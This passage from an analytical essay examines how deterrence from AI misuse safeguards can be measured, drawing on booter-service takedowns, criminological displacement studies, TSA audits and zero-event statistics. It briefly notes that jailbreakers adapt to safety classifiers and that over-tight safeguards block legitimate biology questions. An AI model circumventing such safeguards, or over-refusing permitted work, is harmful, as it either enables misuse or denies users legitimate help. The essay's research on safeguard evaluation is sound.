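| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing linked to the Mirai attacks and other police action, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
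| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

By this measure, closing a place where customers found booters prevented more attacks than taking down the biggest booter.

Collier and colleagues identified the drops first and then looked for events that could explain them, which makes false matches easier. Their timeline has twelve dated events in this period, and about 30% of weeks fall within a month after one of them. A single drop could therefore easily match an event by chance, but five randomly timed drops would all match only about 0.2% of the time. Court cases had no consistent effect, and other events that might have disrupted the market happened around the time of the large drop in October 2018.

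Comparing countries provides another check. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell by 24% in the US and 29% in Germany, but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. Collier and colleagues think the rise was retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The same study has the best evidence of deterrence through advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. The study compared the UK with the US, where the adverts did not appear. On an index that set both countries at 100 in June 2016, the slope of the trend during 2017 was 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. During the campaign, it fell to −0.1 in the UK and rose to 6.8 in the US.

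A British man was sentenced in the vDOS case just before the campaign, but the effect of his sentencing lasted three weeks, so it can't explain six months without growth. The comparison still rests on one campaign in one country. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed short-term results.

### Six weeks

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger police operation. Police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters in December 2022 and another 13 domains in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned people who registered. The fake sites were meant to make customers worry that the next booter they joined might belong to the police, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the research on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

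Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned. The reopened sites from the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. But the number of attacks, which had fallen by 20–40% after the first wave, recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect on the number of attacks.

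The number of attacks recovered, but counting only visits to the seized booters and their replacements would have made the operation look like a lasting success. Attacks recovered because new, smaller booters opened and customers may have switched to other services. At least a quarter of the internet addresses that visited seized sites visited more than one, so many customers already knew of alternatives. An AI developer that counts misuse only on its own servers could overestimate a safeguard's effect in a similar way.

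Even the initial fall may not be entirely due to the police. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Converting their published coefficients into percentages gives:

| Source of the counts | After the December 2022 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy computers | −39% | −37% |
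| AmpPot decoy computers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, same type of attack | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much without a takedown as with one. In the other two, the takedown appears to have had a larger effect. All four showed a significant fall after the takedown, which did not happen without one. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound because it may combine the effects of the police operation and the holiday. These effects are hard to separate with only two Christmases in the data.

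Offenders can also change methods. After the 2018 seizures, attacks of the type that the decoy computers detect stopped increasing, but booters' own totals kept rising from March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were moving to a different type of attack. A researcher with data only from the decoy computers could have mistaken this change for lasting deterrence.

### Does blocked crime move next door?

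Criminologists have studied displacement most often in situational crime prevention, which makes particular offences harder or riskier by changing their setting, for example with better locks or lighting. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed them to check whether crime had moved. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether one form of displacement had occurred, or its opposite, "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among places, times or targets that the measure did not cover. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

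Two reviewers recorded whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, whatever its size, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The 26% is therefore not the share of blocked offenders who went elsewhere, and these percentages can't supply the number of people who move in the previous section's formula. The Center advises using the results only as a general guide. It also reports that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gains, which is more useful for the formula.

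A crime prevention measure can reduce crime in nearby places that it doesn't cover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that burglaries fell across the whole Kirkholt housing estate in England after some houses received extra protection. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute such effects to offenders being unsure how far the added risk extends and misjudging whether the crime is still worth the effort.

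Similarly, if one AI company reports a user to the police, other people may assume that every company does so and avoid rival assistants too. The previous section's formula omits this effect, so it could understate what a safeguard prevents. However, a burglar who tries another area has to travel and learn about new targets, whereas opening another chatbot takes seconds. Displacement may therefore be more common among AI users than in Guerette and Bowers' evaluations.

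### Not starting, or stopping sooner

A measure can deter people from starting to offend, make offenders stop sooner, or make them offend less often. Total offence counts rarely show which of these happened. The decoy experiments measured whether people went through with a single act, but not whether they had done it before. The first wave of takedowns reduced attacks for a few weeks, which could mean that customers paused or couldn't find a working booter.

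Collier and colleagues interpret the UK adverts as having deterred new customers, because attacks stopped growing but did not fall. The same pattern would appear if the adverts had instead made more existing customers leave. Suppose booters have 1,000 customers, and each month 100 join and 50 leave. The total would stop growing if adverts halved the number who join or doubled the number who leave. Only records of when individual customers joined and left could show which happened.

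The difference matters for an uplift model because deterring people from starting reduces the number of attempts, while making them stop sooner reduces the time they persist. In the worked example, ten attempts a year at misusing the safeguarded model produced 0.21 expected successes. If fear of arrest deters two of the ten actors, and both would have given up after a month anyway, expected successes fall only to 0.20. If it instead makes the one actor who would have persisted for a year stop after three months, expected successes fall to 0.11, even though there are still ten attempts.

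### What AI misuse has in common with these cases

The conditions that made these studies possible hold for some kinds of AI misuse but not for others.

| Condition | In the studies above | Common AI abuse, such as sexualised images | Attempts to make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many events | Yes: tens of thousands of attacks a week | Yes | No |
| Observable act | Yes, though some sensors detect only one type of attack | Partly: the developer sees requests on its own servers, and outsiders see what people post | Rarely: much of the work happens offline or looks like research |
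| Comparison group | Random assignment, another country or another year | Possible, if developers randomise or stagger a measure | Very hard to find |
| Impulsive offenders | Often | Often | Unlikely: attempts take weeks or months |

In the booter studies, decoy computers could detect an attack regardless of which website had sold it, so researchers could see when attacks moved from one website to another. No equivalent record covers misuse across all AI assistants.

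Many of the offenders in these studies were also easier to deter than a determined attacker. Visitors to the decoy site could leave with one click and lose nothing. Few visitors to the seized booters hid their internet address. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts worked by correcting a common belief that booter attacks are harmless and effectively legal. Someone planning a mass killing already knows it is illegal. A warning could still make them more afraid of being caught, but these studies don't show by how much.

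For common kinds of abuse, a developer could copy the decoy experiment without weakening its safeguards. It would refuse every harmful request, show a random half of the people refused a warning about account bans and police reports, and record who asked again. If the warning worked as well as the best one on the decoy site, a test with about 60 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This would test whether a warning makes people stop sooner on that service, but it would leave out anyone who never made a first request.

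To measure whether people are deterred from starting to misuse an assistant, a campaign would have to reach them before they use it, as the UK adverts did. A developer could choose some regions at random, advertise there that it reports serious misuse, and then compare the number of new accounts that make harmful requests in those regions with the number elsewhere. A fall in the regions with adverts could still mean that people had chosen another assistant, so several developers would need to share their counts.

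## Why is a deterrent effect so hard to validate?

A developer could run experiments like these on common abuse within months. But developers build their strictest safeguards against attacks so rare that none might have happened even without the safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts this with flood risk, where actuaries can check a model against records of past floods. Nobody has such records for catastrophic misuse of AI, and the safeguards are meant to prevent the events that would produce them.

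### Ten quiet years prove little

Surgeons face a small version of this problem when an operation has not yet caused any complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind them that if none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 operations without a complication, it could be as high as 3%.

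The rule also works for years. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λ × T reaches about 3, so:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ years without an attack

| Rate to rule out | Years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 a year (about one attack every three years) | 10 |
| 1.5% a year (the median expert's forecast if AI matched a top team of virologists) | 200 |
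| 0.3% a year (the median expert's forecast for 2028 without that condition) | 1,000 |

Judging a safeguard is even harder, because it means telling two low rates apart. Suppose the rate is 1.5% a year if the safeguard doesn't work and 0.3% if it does. Ten quiet years have an 86% chance in the first case and a 97% chance in the second. Someone who thought the two equally likely should therefore raise their confidence in the safeguard only from 50% to 53%. A single attack would lower it from 50% to 17%, and it would take more than 130 quiet years to make up for that. (Investigators would also have to establish whether AI played any part in the attack.)

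Counting people instead of years doesn't help much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Suppose 200,000 people have earned such doctorates since then and held them for an average of 12 years. That makes 2.4 million person-years without a deadlier attack, so the rate of deadlier attacks could still be as high as 1.25 per million people per year. Righetti estimated that only 0.03 per million people with science or engineering degrees would even try, with an upper limit of 0.3, and the historical record is too short to improve on that guess.

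The best response is to test the model's assumptions about individual steps rather than wait for the outcome. If a model assumes that 10% of novices can complete a certain step, researchers can check this with a few hundred volunteers. The workshop paper calls this partial validation and suggests comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The comparison has to come first because a result can't test an estimate that it was used to produce.

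Testing a model's links works only if researchers test the ones that matter. The Aum Shinrikyo cult managed to make sarin but bungled its release, and killed far fewer people than it might have. Most evaluations of biological risk cover laboratory work, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. A model could therefore be wrong overall even if it is right about every link that researchers have tested.

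### People who never try leave no record

A safeguard that deters many people can produce the same records as one that nobody needed, and an uplift model with a fixed number of attempts can't distinguish the two cases either.

Airport security has had the same problem for decades. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined six measures used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), including air marshals, who travel on flights to stop attacks. TSA had no data on whether any of the six deterred attackers. Officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US carrier since 2002, but they had no specific evidence that air marshals were the reason. Stronger cockpit doors or better passenger checks could also explain the lack of hijackings.

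In 2014, an online al-Qaeda magazine advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. This gave TSA one visible sign of deterrence, but it is as much evidence of displacement, because an attacker who follows the advice may simply choose another airport.

GAO suggested simulating attackers' decisions. Researchers at a government-funded centre suggested that TSA could let its undercover testers choose how to attack and record which security measures they avoided. An AI developer could adapt this by giving testers a harmless goal, letting them choose between several AI assistants and a library, and telling them how each assistant's developer responds to misuse. Their choices would show which safeguards people avoid when they want to succeed. But testers have no reason to fear prison, so the test would probably understate how much the threat of police action deters misuse.

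Changing a safeguard can also reveal its effect, but only if somebody has recorded what happened before. TSA has sent air marshals to help at the Mexican border since 2019, which could have been a chance to study the effect of having fewer on flights. According to Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts air security* (2024), an inspector general found that TSA couldn't assess the impact, partly because it had no baseline goals for measuring the marshals' everyday work. GAO did report in 2024 that TSA had commissioned several studies of deterrence after the 2017 audit and used them in decisions about its security measures.

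### Volunteers are not attackers

Researchers cannot ethically or legally recruit people who want to commit mass murder, yet seven of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews were meant to improve understanding of worst-case misuse.

Trials with volunteers can put bounds on what attackers could do. If untrained volunteers complete a task with AI, then untrained people can do it. If they fail, attackers might still succeed, unless the volunteers were at least as able, as well equipped and as good at using AI as the attackers. Volunteers are often worse at using AI, as the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were. Researchers can get a better upper bound by also testing specialists, or the model by itself.

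Intent and persistence are much harder to study in trials with volunteers. Attackers may persist longer than volunteers because they are committed to a cause rather than working for a fee, or they may give up sooner because they risk prison and volunteers don't. A trial could therefore understate or overstate how long attackers persist, and nobody knows which is more likely.

Intent may also matter more than skill. Thousands of people gain advanced training in biology each year and almost none attack anyone, so the main protection so far may have been that few people want to. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. The counterargument is that the few people with the motive have usually lacked the skill, which AI might give them. On that view, trials of skill measure the factor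 that is changing, even if they can't measure how many people have the motive.

Researchers have to get evidence about intent and persistence from interviews with offenders, court records or decoy websites, all of which miss people who never start.

### Estimates expire

A model may be out of date by the time researchers publish their results, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and checking an estimate of its risk takes even longer. Attackers' techniques also change. When Anthropic reported its red-teaming results in May 2025, most language models did not yet have classifiers guarding them. The company expected jailbreakers to develop techniques against classifiers as these safeguards became more common, and defenders to improve in response. An attacker today could therefore need more or fewer hours than a red team needed in 2025.

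Comparing against a world without AI is also getting harder. The workshop paper notes that records of attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as AI spreads, often unnoticed, into ordinary tools. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to find out what people can do without AI.

A former TSA chief of staff similarly told GAO that the agency had not compared the costs and benefits of all its measures because the system was always changing to meet new threats. He agreed that the comparison would still be useful.

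One solution is to test the estimation method rather than each estimate. A prediction about one AI model may be useless within a year, but a developer that makes the same kind of prediction for ten releases in a row can compare ten predictions with ten results. If the predictions are usually close, and the developer has kept its method fixed across releases, it has some reason to trust the eleventh.

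Developers can also track the assumptions behind their estimates. Workshop participants wanted a list of every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for each and the level of confidence in it. The team maintaining the risk model would revise it whenever something undermined an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

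### Secrecy and self-assessment

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of a safeguard test, since a full account could help attackers find the remaining weaknesses. But they may also withhold details for other reasons. Anthropic published its 2025 safeguards report in redacted form and explained that the full version also contained proprietary information and preliminary analyses. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

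Three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, because of proprietary or security concerns. Even published reports can omit details that would be safe to disclose. One interviewee said it was often difficult to tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

A company that measures its own safeguard benefits from a good result and may also decide what counts as one. Anthropic's policy required its safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company chose how to interpret this standard, acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible, and concluded that it had met the one it chose. It published its reasoning, which many companies do not do, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

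TSA's experience suggests that self-assessment can inflate results. In fiscal year 2015, the agency hired a contractor to run undercover tests of checkpoint screening at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in these tests than in those run by local TSA staff, so the pass rates TSA had reported were probably too high, according to GAO. The screeners may, for example, have recognised the colleagues who tested them, so the gap need not mean that anyone cheated.

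Outside evaluators would help if they are independent. Workshop participants argued that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. The workshop paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. But evaluators still need the developer's cooperation to access its systems. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, though whether a developer agrees to such terms can depend on who has more bargaining power.

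Developers could also publish the general findings of a risk model and share the detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies, as the workshop proposed. The public would still have to trust the technical body, but that body could say whether the developer's public summary matched the full evidence. Workshop participants also wanted legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

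Outsiders can sometimes find serious problems without any secret data. TSA cited 178 sources to support a list of behaviours that were supposed to reveal dangerous passengers. GAO read them and found that 175 provided no valid evidence for those behaviours.

### The cost of too much caution

Clymer and colleagues concede that making every assumption pessimistic can lead to false alarms, though doing so is tempting when nobody can check an estimate.

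Pessimism can build up quickly even in a simple calculation. Suppose an attacker has to get past two independent layers of protection, and testers try each layer 100 times without success. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for each layer. Multiplying these gives 0.09% for both. But if both true rates were 3%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be only about 0.25%, not 5%. The highest combined risk that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is about 0.02% (1.5% × 1.5%), a quarter of the first figure. With four layers, multiplying the separate limits would overstate the combined limit 256 times. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding. (If a single jailbreak can defeat several layers at once, they are not independent, and multiplying the limits could understate the risk instead.)

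An uplift model subtracts the attacks that would happen without AI, so a high estimate of those attacks makes the assistant look safer, even though the same estimate would be cautious when calculating total risk.

A model that sets a cautious upper limit on risk is also harder to test. Ten years without an attack would be consistent with an annual risk of at most 10%, whether the true risk was 8% or 0.01%. Only attacks could refute that limit, so the higher it is, the less likely anyone is to find it wrong.

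False alarms also harm legitimate users. Suppose a developer wrongly concludes that its safeguards are too weak and tightens them until they block an extra 1% of legitimate biology questions. If students and researchers ask a million such questions a week, 10,000 more will go unanswered each week. There would probably have been no attack either way, so the absence of one wouldn't show the developer that the change was unnecessary.

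*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that haven't happened yet, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends using all the available information and carrying the full uncertainty through the calculation. A developer could follow this advice by publishing its best estimate with a range and applying caution once, when it decides how much risk to accept. Others could then at least test the estimate.

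### What partial validation would look like

Before changing a safeguard, a developer could register predictions with an outside body. For a new classifier in one field, it could predict how many more hours red-teamers would need, what share of refused users would try again within a month, and how many new accounts would make harmful requests. For comparison, it could also predict no change in a similar field without the classifier.

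Twenty predictions would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. Suppose the developer gives a range for each one and says it is 80% sure that the result will fall inside. If 80% is the right figure, about 16 of the 20 results should fall inside their ranges, and there is only a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. If the ranges capture only half of results, that chance is 87%. These figures assume that the results are independent, so 20 predictions about the same classifier would provide less evidence than 20 about different safeguards.

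Economists test forecasts of this kind. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with the results of 39 papers. The models had no internet access, and the study excluded papers whose results were already public. It concludes that forecasts of causal effects can already be useful, and that repeating the exercise in different settings could show when they are reliable. For AI misuse, the closest equivalents are the forecasts of the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, which were about skill rather than deterrence.

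Developers could first test their uplift models on frequent harms, such as fraud or sexualised images, where results arrive within weeks. If a model can't predict how many people give up after a refusal in those cases, developers have little reason to trust it on biological weapons. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the model could be right about impulsive offenders and wrong about committed ones. The data are also poor in some fields. Workshop participants noted that reports of cyberattacks often give very different figures for the damage, and that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved.

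Teams could better separate real change from chance by repeating the same trial with the shared tasks and fixed model versions that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted. If five teams each gave the tasks to 76 people without AI, their combined control group would have 380 people, close to the 430 per group needed to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%. The teams would have to keep the tasks secret between trials, or the answers might end up in later models' training data.

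If no outcome is available, researchers can compare several models built by different teams. The models' estimates of the amount of harm may differ, but if they all show one safeguard preventing more harm than another, that is enough for some decisions. Workshop participants thought this kind of agreement could be more useful than precise figures. Agreement is weaker evidence if every team made the same assumption, such as a fixed number of attempts.

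The scarcest data are about attempts that people abandon. Companies could each record how often refused users try again and when they stop, then pool the data through a neutral organisation. Workshop participants suggested NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example, because it was created when companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Suppose 100 users stop using their accounts at one company after a refusal, and the pooled records show that 30 of them continued at another company. Then at most 70 gave up. The number could be much lower, because some may have moved to an open-weight model on their own computers. Matching users across companies would also raise serious privacy concerns.
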